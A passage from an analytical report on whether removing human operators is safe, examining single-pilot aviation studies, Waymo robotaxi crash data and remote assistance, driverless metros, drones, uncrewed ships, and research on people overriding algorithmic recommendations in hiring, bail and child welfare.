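A pilot woken to help can think poorly for up to 35 minutes, a state called sleep inertia. The proposed procedure therefore keeps the woken pilot away from the controls and out of decisions for a fixed time. Most pilots in the A350 experiment struggled to follow this rule, and they thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to sit and wait during an emergency. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have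 to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.

The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews dealt with an engine fire. This is only mildly reassuring, because the resting pilot had already been awake for a few minutes and was back in the cockpit when the fire started. Crews did say they found it hard to work as a team again.

A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check decisions. During a simulated medical emergency in the A350, one pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to and discovered the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. The cross-check was clearly useful here, but one error can't show how common such errors would be. Having a second pilot also doesn't guarantee a cross-check, as when the TransAsia crew shut down the wrong engine.

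Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that the proposal was dangerous. The manufacturers said the new aircraft would monitor the pilot and help with briefings but did not supply details of these systems, so the researchers repeatedly wrote that they could not estimate how well the systems would work. EASA therefore limits the conclusion to current cockpit designs.

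Regulators are right to put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard. But this study does not show that a single pilot could never be safe in cruise, because a lack of evidence is not evidence of harm. European rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, with another 20 minutes to recover. Airlines could record what happens during these naps to gather evidence about shorter periods with one pilot on duty.

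EASA now plans to develop the new technology on flights with two pilots first and to consider smaller crews only if it proves its worth there. Keeping two pilots during development would let airlines count how often a monitoring system missed an impaired pilot whom a colleague noticed, and how often it raised false alarms. EASA also wants a way to prevent security threats, a need that the alleged attack on flydubai 1073 has since made more urgent.

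### Business jets with one pilot or two

Single-pilot flying is already common in private and military aviation (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*). Its accident records have an advantage over simulators because they include real crashes. A 2026 comparison of business jets flown by one and two pilots found that the second pilot made no difference for some models.

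Such comparisons are difficult to interpret because operators do not choose crew size at random. A jet with one pilot may be flown by its owner, while a jet with two may belong to a company that employs full-time professionals and trains them more often. If the two-pilot jets crash less, the training may explain part of the difference. The comparison could also understate the benefit of a second pilot, for example if operators add one on the most demanding trips. Comparing crews on the same aircraft model at least removes differences between aircraft.

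If an aircraft model shows no difference in accident rate between single-pilot and two-pilot flights, one person may be able to manage its cockpit well, or it may have had too few accidents to reveal one. Suppose a second pilot halves a model's accident rate from four to two per million hours, and the model flies 500,000 hours with each size of crew. We would expect two accidents with one pilot and one with two. By chance, the two-pilot flights would still have at least as many accidents as the single-pilot flights about 39 percent of the time.

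In September 2026 the FAA withdrew the exemptions that had let pilots fly older Cessna Citation jets alone, and it later put the withdrawal under review. Regulators can act out of caution, so the decision isn't independent evidence that flying these jets alone is dangerous. But if owners who used to fly alone now have to bring a second pilot, researchers could get better evidence by comparing the same people in the same aircraft before and after the change. They would have to account for owners who sold their jets or flew less, and because the fleet is small, they might need to count serious incidents as well as crashes.

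### Who wants smaller crews and who opposes them

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, campaigns to keep two pilots in every airliner. Its members' jobs depend on the outcome, although they would also be on board if a smaller crew failed. ALPA's *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck* cites the NASA and FAA experiment as part of "a wealth of objective evidence" that flying alone raises workload until safety suffers. The errors and landings in the experiment support this for the 737, but much of the evidence is less objective than the union suggests. The participants were themselves airline pilots, who rated single-pilot flying "unacceptable" even when nothing had gone wrong. The checklist times and runway excursions are better evidence because they depend less on the pilots' opinions of flying alone.

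ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) presents two pilots as the key to safe and secure flying. It also cites polls in which the public disapproves of smaller crews. Those polls matter to airlines selling tickets, but passengers have no special knowledge of how often a second pilot prevents an accident.

Manufacturers have the opposite interest. *Single-pilot airline operations* reports that most major aircraft makers and avionics suppliers are working on single-pilot aircraft. These companies hope to sell to airlines that want to spend less on pilots or can't recruit enough. Several of the NASA papers had a lead author or co-author from Rockwell Collins, an avionics supplier, and one stated aim was to identify technology that might eventually allow single-pilot flights. This connection may have made the researchers more inclined to recommend new equipment as the remedy, but it gives no reason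 to doubt the measurements, which were unfavorable to single pilots in the existing cockpit.

Manufacturers are interested in letting one pilot sleep in cruise, but the savings are uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer shifts, and airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training. Longer shifts might mean that pilots start their time alone more tired than those in the A320 experiment, in which case its results would no longer be a good guide to the risk.

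## Safety records of vehicles that run without an operator on board

Some cars, metro trains and military aircraft already run with no operator on board, though airliners still have pilots. The most detailed safety record is for the robotaxis run by Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google.

### Waymo's first 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages and differences imply roughly these counts:

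| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

With only three serious crashes, chance could have affected the count considerably. Allowing for that, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent. The reduction happens to be close to NHTSA's 94 percent figure for driver error, but unlike that older figure, it comes from comparing crash rates with and without a driver.

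Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where the cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so they give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, they also adjust for the 32 percent that go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. They make no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so the benchmark probably understates how often human drivers have them.

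*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, presents the method and an earlier set of results. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmarks, 92 percent fewer with pedestrians, 82 percent fewer with cyclists, and 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists. With nearly five times as many miles, the reductions are now 96, 93, 86 and 82 percent, respectively, so the early results were not due to chance.

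The cars improve least on rear-end crashes. Waymo has had 88 of these with injuries, against a benchmark of 169, and they make up almost half of all its injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crashes for driverless cars from every company that reports to NHTSA. In the more severe rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind about eight times as often as the driverless car hit the vehicle in front. This is what we would expect if the cars avoided most of the mistakes human drivers make but could do less about other people's mistakes.

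### Objections to the comparison

Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, mentions three complaints about Waymo's figures. The cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, catastrophic crashes are too rare to estimate their rate with confidence, and much of the data comes from Waymo itself.

The cars drive only on mapped city streets, so the results don't show how they would manage on a snowy mountain road. This restriction doesn't make the comparison with human drivers unfair, because the benchmark comes from the same cities, but the result depends heavily on which human driving within each city is counted. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who compared Waymo with human drivers for the insurers' institute, used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland, and got 1.27. The allowance for unreported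 crashes explains some of the gap, but most of it seems to come from where people were driving.

Waymo's weighting is probably fairer for a taxi service that works mostly in dense districts, but the result is sensitive to it. Against the lower benchmark, Waymo's current rate in San Francisco would be 47 percent lower than human drivers' instead of 90 percent lower. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo had only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes there, compared with 76 percent fewer in Phoenix. In Austin its rate was 3 percent higher than human drivers', but this is based on only two crashes.

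Neither benchmark adjusts for the time of day. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. If that is because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are generally higher, the comparison is a little unfair to Waymo.

The critics are right that Waymo has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, which is why it does not report them separately. At the human rate that Teoh and colleagues recorded, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes, and Waymo would need to have had no more than one for the difference to be clear. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, and its cars avoided most of them. But the simulations covered only crashes that human drivers had been in, and a driverless car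 could have fatal crashes that a human driver would not.

The objection to relying on company data is weaker than it was. Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, and anyone can download the reports. Teoh and colleagues read them independently and discarded those too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. They relied on Waymo for the mileage, but the company would have had to overstate it threefold to produce their 68 percent reduction if there were no real reduction. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted by Waymo (2026), considered the consistency across cities a point in favour of the results. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepted that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but thought federal data collection was not good enough to monitor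 a large expansion.

A better objection is that driverless cars are often empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Among crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This reply is convincing, and it makes the airbag figure the safer one to quote.

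Robotaxis also drive extra miles without passengers. If 40 percent of Waymo's miles were driven empty, an 82 percent reduction in crashes per mile would be a 70 percent reduction per mile of passenger travel. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by over 80 percent to cause more crashes overall, but this is incorrect. A robotaxi trip that replaces human driving could involve five times the distance before crashes increased, while one that replaces a walk or a train journey adds some risk however well the car drives.

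The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers in old cars. This is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because those drivers are on its roads. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver needs a comparison with professional drivers, but Waymo has found no public data on taxi drivers good enough to make one. The closest substitute is a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which compared insurance claims for the robotaxis with those for human drivers of recent car models. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims, which suggests that newer safety equipment doesn't explain much of its advantage.

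Finally, Waymo's record shows that one company has replaced drivers safely in certain cities, but not that any company could. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would probably have realised that someone was under the car. Cruise stopped driverless service that month and never resumed it. It had not published the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate, so the best available record comes from a company that stayed in operation.

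### When a human backup matters most

Waymo's early tests suggest how much the person in the driver's seat contributed to safety. In 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators ready to take over at any moment. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) replayed the sensor data from each takeover through the software version in the car that day to simulate what it would have done without the operator. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's real path, they used a model of human reactions to estimate whether the other person would have braked or swerved in time.

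*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* counts 47 collisions and minor contacts over 6.1 million miles of automated driving, including 65,000 miles without an operator. Of these, 18 were real and 29 occurred in simulations of what would have happened if the operator had not intervened. Operators prevented 27 of the 47, or 57 percent. The figure of 62 percent that people sometimes cite counts all 29 simulated cases, but in two of them there was a real collision that the operator only made milder. Many of the prevented collisions would have been trivial, since the count includes a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

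More than 99.9 percent of takeovers would not have been followed by any contact even if the operator had not intervened, so there must have been at least 29,000 takeovers. Most had nothing to do with safety. Counting every takeover as a rescue would have exaggerated the operators' contribution about a thousandfold. Counting every malfunction that an airline crew manages as a rescue risks the same kind of error.

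With operators on board, there were two real and five simulated crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag. These counts allow a rough comparison with Waymo's later record in Phoenix.

| Driving in the Phoenix area | Airbag crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| 2019 software alone, partly simulated | 1.15 |
| 2019 software with an operator | 0.33 |
| Driverless cars through June 2026 | 0.30 |
| Human benchmark for the driverless cars | 1.32 |

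In 2019 the software alone was probably about as safe as an average driver, and adding an operator made it more than three times safer. The driverless cars now do about as well as the software and the operator did together. If an operator could still prevent five crashes in seven, putting one back in the car would avoid about 0.2 airbag crashes per million miles, a quarter of the benefit in 2019. The benefit might be even smaller, because an operator can do little about a car approaching from behind.

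These numbers are rough because seven crashes is a small sample, the two periods cover different streets, and the simulations depend on Waymo's model of how other people react. Schwall and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, acknowledged that the simulations might include some crashes that would not have happened and miss others that would have. They also expected Waymo's operators to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers, because the company had picked people with good records, trained them and watched them for drowsiness. By contrast, the operator in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had been looking at a phone.

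Operators were valuable partly because their interventions helped engineers build systems that needed them less. Waymo added each takeover to a library of situations that it used to test later software, so one operator's good judgment could improve every car in the fleet. NASA's engineers had similarly written a program based on what pilots learned about steering with the engines. An organisation that removes its operators early loses these lessons as well as the operators' ability to step in when the automation fails.

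### The people who remain

Waymo's cars can request help from a remote worker in confusing situations, such as when a traffic cone is oddly placed. The worker answers a question or suggests a path, and the car continues to drive itself. Waymo credits this remote assistance with helping it expand safely. Other staff clean, charge and repair the cars, talk to the police after a crash, and collect stuck cars. The company has also paid delivery workers in Atlanta to close doors that passengers left open.

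In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, so the workers can't be driving the cars in the ordinary sense. By contrast, the New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 people per car, although this included other operations staff.

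Waymo's crash rates measure the combined performance of its software and remote staff. In the removal model, some recoveries credited to the automation may have been made by remote workers. Outsiders can't tell how many, because Waymo has not published how often a remote worker's answer prevented a crash. Remote workers can also cause harm. In January 2024, one wrongly told a Waymo car in San Francisco to proceed through a red light, and a moped rider braked and fell.

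On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that left about a third of San Francisco without electricity and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars blocked traffic while they waited, and Waymo suspended its service.

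Suppose each of 3,000 cars requests help once an hour and each request takes half a minute. On average, 25 workers are busy, and a staff of 70 copes easily. If a power cut makes 1,000 cars in one city request help every five minutes, that city alone needs 100 workers. A few workers can support many cars while the cars have unrelated problems, but a power cut gives many cars the same problem at once. The dark signals also confused human drivers, but each car with a driver had someone on board to decide what to do.

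Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would need human confirmation less often. This may well be the right remedy, but it also removes a human check that the company had added as a precaution. Waymo's crash statistics don't include the blocked streets, and they wouldn't include harm to a patient if a stationary robotaxi delayed an ambulance.

### Metros and military drones

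Fully automatic metros have carried passengers since Lille opened one in 1983. Their example suggests that removing the driver is easiest where engineers can also prevent most unexpected events. The trains run on closed tracks, often with platform doors that keep people off the tracks. Staff in a control room watch the line, and others can board a train that breaks down. When Paris automated its oldest metro line, a conversion it completed in 2012, it also installed platform doors, so any improvement in safety could have come from the doors, the automation or both.

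Two train accidents illustrate the opposite risks of having no driver and of having a person drive on an automated line. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire kept a driverless train's motors from receiving the command to change direction. The train set off backwards and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A driver might have noticed within a few metres. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an automatic train with 213 passengers collided with an empty train that an employee was driving manually in the wrong direction after a fault. Mixing automatic and manual driving was more dangerous there than either would have been alone.

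Military drones had a much worse early safety record. Bloomberg calculated in 2012 that the US Air Force's three main types had 9.31 accidents per 100,000 flying hours, about three times the average for all its aircraft. This is weak evidence against removing pilots, because drones still have pilots, who work on the ground. These pilots fly by camera, without feeling the aircraft move, and a satellite link can delay their commands. In a 2006 study of 221 American military drone mishaps, Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues found that operators' actions or working conditions played a part in about 60 percent.

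The drones were also cheaper than most crewed aircraft and had fewer backup systems, which the Air Force could accept because a crash would not kill the pilot. Their accident rates fell as the fleets matured. The early record is a reason for caution about moving operators farther away and calling the aircraft unmanned. Uber's plan to put air-taxi pilots in a bunker on the ground would face the same difficulty.

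### Ships without a crew

Few large ships have sailed without a crew, so researchers have had to imagine what would happen. In *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017) used reports of real accidents to ask whether each would have happened with nobody on board and, if so, whether the consequences would have been different. They examined 100 accidents from 1999 to 2015, according to Bratić's *Review of Autonomous and Remotely Controlled Ships in Maritime Sector*.

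Some researchers have concluded that collisions and groundings would probably become less common with uncrewed ships. But fires and structural failures could do much more damage, because no crew would be aboard to fight a fire, close a valve or pump out a flooded compartment. Wróbel, Krata and Montewka point out in *Towards the Development of a Risk Model for Unmanned Vessels Design* that an uncrewed ship's survival would depend on its designers having anticipated the accident, and possibly on remote controls that still worked.

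This study is more useful than the claim that human error causes 80 percent of accidents at sea, because it separates starting an accident from limiting its damage. It also accounts for severity, which the removal model leaves out. But the researchers already knew how the accidents had ended, and they were judging how those accidents would have gone on ships that did not exist. They also had no reports of accidents that crews had prevented, so the study probably makes removing the crew look better than it would be. It may also make removing the crew look worse in one respect, since a fire on an uncrewed ship can destroy the cargo and pollute the sea but can't kill any crew.

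## Studies of people overriding algorithms and AI advice

Waymo's remote workers help only when a car sends a request. In courts and personnel departments, software more often recommends a decision, which a person can follow or override. Several researchers have compared the results of overrides with what would have happened if people had followed the software, which comes close to testing whether a person should be involved at all.

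### Meehl and the broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' judgments with simple formulas. Meehl considered questions with only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or whether a depressed patient would benefit from a treatment. The expert and the formula worked from the same information. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

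*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that the earliest comparison of expert and statistical prediction Meehl found dates from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each prisoner in Illinois by counting how many of 21 facts about him were favourable. His method was right about 86 percent of the men it classed as unlikely to violate parole and 51 percent of those it classed as likely to. Two prison psychiatrists scored 85 and 80 percent on the first group and 30 and 51 percent on the second. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess made a prediction for everyone.

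Later comparisons mostly had similar results. Recht cites a review from 2000 of 136 predictions. Formulas were more accurate than experts by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, and experts were more accurate by that much in fewer than 6 percent. The rest were close to a tie.

Recht argues that formulas beat human judges "almost by definition" when researchers score both on average accuracy. One of Meehl's examples shows why. A professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, so anyone who always predicts the cinema will be right 90 percent of the time. Someone who tries to guess the exceptions without knowing anything more, and predicts a night at home on a random tenth of Fridays, will be right only 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

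A formula may give a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema one Friday, but a person who knows that the professor has a broken leg will predict a night at home. Meehl accepted that people can notice such things, but a hunch can feel the same as knowledge. When there are two possible answers, overrides improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases that people override. If the formula is normally wrong in 10 percent of cases, people have to pick out cases where it is wrong more than five times as often. A broken leg is easily a good enough reason to override the formula, but a feeling that the professor seemed tired probably isn't.

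### Recruiters who overruled a hiring test

If most overrides were broken-leg cases, people who overrode more often would tend to get better results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) tested this at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. The firms had introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the ratings and were encouraged to use them, but could still hire whomever they preferred.

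The main measure of success was how long new employees stayed. This mattered to the firms because they gave new hires several weeks of paid training, and half left within about 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter, even though recruiters were free to ignore it.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one went unhired. Across 445 recruiters and about 91,000 hires, exceptions averaged 22 percent of the maximum possible with the same applicants and vacancies. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even compared with other recruiters at the same location. For some of the firms, the researchers also had data on each employee's hourly output, and they found no sign that recruiters were accepting shorter stays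 in exchange for more productive staff.

The study's main weakness is that its data included hires but not job offers. If the green applicants had all turned the job down, a recruiter who then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The result also describes recruiters' overall records, so some individual exceptions may have been excellent, but there were too many bad ones for frequent overriding to improve hiring overall.

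### Bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored these risks and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

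A judge who releases more defendants will usually see more of them arrested again. To separate poor predictions from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80 percent of defendants with an algorithm that released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. The court's schedule assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and what those defendants went on to do indicates how risky the whole group was. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate what would have happened if judges had released everyone below that score.

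On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges had similar experience and politics, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often for defendants who looked alike on the facts it used. They differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay bail, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges, unlike the better ones, also reacted to unrelated events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while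 on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points over the following work periods, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

This is strong evidence against assuming that an experienced professional's override is usually a broken-leg case. But these judges had little opportunity to find such cases, and judges with more time might find more. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing itself lasted less than five minutes and usually involved no questions to the defendant.

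The court also can't easily keep only the good overrides, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best 10 percent reliably, even with several years of data. If the court had to choose one rule for all 62 judges, following the algorithm at the same release rates would have led to fewer missed court dates and arrests.

### Child-welfare screeners with faulty scores

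In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people who answer the child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score between 1 and 20, calculated from public records. If the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The county later found that a technical fault had corrupted some of the scores, partly because database searches had wrongly returned zeros.

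De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated about 30 percent of the families whose score was correct or too high and almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low. Screeners were about equally likely to investigate families who should have had the highest scores, whatever score was displayed.

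Screeners were less successful when the score was too high. If a family was flagged, screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66 percent of all flagged families and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. What the caller had said may have justified some of the investigations of mistakenly flagged families.

The "correct" score is only the algorithm's prediction from correct data, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a screener was right. Better evidence comes from the social workers who then visited the families. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed score was lower than the correct one, compared with 15 percent of the others.

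The screeners probably didn't notice the fault itself, but they listened to the call and could look up the family's records, where the missing history was still visible. They had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well, and Bainbridge's argument about fading skills gives some reason to doubt it.

If the county had let the score decide automatically, the fault would have determined which families it investigated, so having the screeners there was a real safety benefit. This doesn't show that screeners would improve on a working algorithm. The fault was a fairly mild test, because the displayed scores were usually close to the correct ones. A routine software check comparing the score's inputs with the database might also have caught the missing records earlier.

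The findings on the screeners and the judges are less contradictory than they seem. The judges used a short report to override an algorithm that worked as intended. The screeners overrode a faulty algorithm using correct information that it lacked, which is what makes a broken-leg override work.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

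The average combines opposite results. Pairing people with AI beat either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). A person made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

An experiment with equally accurate AI systems on different tasks illustrates this. The last column below is a calculation added for comparison, which assumes that people and the AI made mistakes independently and that someone always picked the right answer when either had it.

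| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Perfect choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

People chose almost perfectly with the birds, but with the reviews they did slightly worse than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Some of the apparent room for improvement was not real, because people who are right 55 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question are mostly guessing and can't tell which of their guesses are correct.

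Because the systems in these experiments are now old and most were not generative AI, the same researchers built an automated review that AI agents keep up to date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report its results as of October 2026, based on 420 papers about generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.35). Without outliers, the second figure is −0.20. That comparison also slightly understates how well the combination does, because the better performer is chosen after the results are known and may have been partly lucky.

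The newer models haven't clearly changed the pattern, since the uncertainty ranges of the old and new estimates overlap. But peer-reviewed experiments take time to publish, so many of the models in the review were probably weaker than those available in late 2026. Stronger models working alone would outperform people working alone on more tasks, and in the older experiments, adding a person reduced performance on such tasks.

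Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new review measured how the AI did alone. The others can show whether AI helps a doctor or lawyer, but they can't show whether the two together do better than the AI alone, which is what matters when deciding whether to remove the human. The review also mixes students, paid online participants and professionals, so its average is a poor guide to any particular expert job.

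The medical studies that Angelova and colleagues cite have mixed results, and all of them predate current models. In a 2021 study, most of doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat were not justified by differences in how patients responded to treatment. In a 2022 study, doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medication less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more. In a 2023 experiment, radiologists given an AI's predictions were no more accurate on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient.

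### Why some overrides help

The overrides that helped in these studies relied on relevant information that the machine lacked, an advantage that can disappear. Burgess needed someone to summarize each prisoner's life in 21 points, while a language model can now read a whole medical record, as Recht notes. If the broken leg is in the record, the machine can take it into account too. The operator's remaining advantage is mostly in knowing things that nobody has written down, such as how a caller sounded.

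A person also has to recognise when the machine is wrong, which is easier when the answer can be checked. A birdwatcher can look at the picture again, but a judge can't look up whether a defendant will come back to court. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes. One is automation bias, where people follow a machine despite contrary evidence they could have seen. The other is losing trust in a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than they are. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in tasks like diagnosis, where there is an answer to be found, and loss of trust mostly in predictions about what people will do.

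Even a skilled reviewer adds little by making the same mistakes as the machine. Suppose an AI and a reviewer working alone would each be wrong in 10 percent of cases. Both will be wrong in only 1 percent if their mistakes are independent, but in the full 10 percent if the same cases mislead them, and then the review achieves nothing. The child-welfare screeners avoided this problem because they could open the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, screeners might have spotted the fault but might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

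Checking takes time, and earlier research found that time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice. Requiring human review therefore doesn't guarantee a useful check if the reviewer has a minute per case. Dividing the work may be better than having a person review all of it. In the new review, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

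Incentives can change how often people follow a machine without making them better at judging it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but arrests and missed court dates hardly changed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge may expect less blame for releasing someone if the algorithm advised it.

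### Rare cases

Most of these studies score people on average accuracy, which gives a rare disaster the same weight as an everyday mistake. Suppose a person reviews 10,000 decisions by an AI, corrects 100 ordinary mistakes and overturns 200 correct decisions, adding a net 100 ordinary mistakes. In another 10 cases, the AI gets the answer badly wrong because it lacks a decisive fact, and the person catches six of these errors. The person has made the system almost one percentage point less accurate, but has reduced the total harm if each of those six errors would have done more than about 17 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

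An experiment would probably miss the benefit of having a person handle rare cases. Vaccaro and colleagues mention studies that tested people on as many as 500 images and as few as 15. If one case in 1,000 is rare in this sense, a random sample of 500 has a 61 percent chance of containing none, and a sample of 15 has more than a 98 percent chance. Researchers who leave out strange or unclear cases make the problem worse. Poor results on ordinary cases therefore don't prove that a person is useless in rare ones.

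They don't prove that the person is useful there either. Anyone can justify keeping a reviewer by imagining a bad enough disaster. In the example, a person who caught one rare error out of 10, instead of six, would be worth keeping only if each rare error did 100 times the harm of an ordinary mistake. Someone who has agreed with a machine thousands of times may have stopped looking carefully. Some overrides cause the disaster, as when the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling.

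Meehl answered that once an expert's unusual insight has led to a definite prediction, "we can check up on him actuarially". An organisation could have reviewers write down the fact behind each override before anyone knows the result, and later count how often the overrides were right. It could also plant errors among ordinary cases, as the fault in Allegheny County did by accident, with safeguards to correct any that reviewers miss. That would measure how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they overturn, though only for the kinds of error that the organisation thought to plant.

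## Reports from work now done by AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files or filling in web forms. Unlike an algorithm that advises a bail judge before the judge decides, an agent usually acts first, and a person may check the result later or not at all. Much of the published evidence on agents comes from the companies that build them.

### How much work has moved

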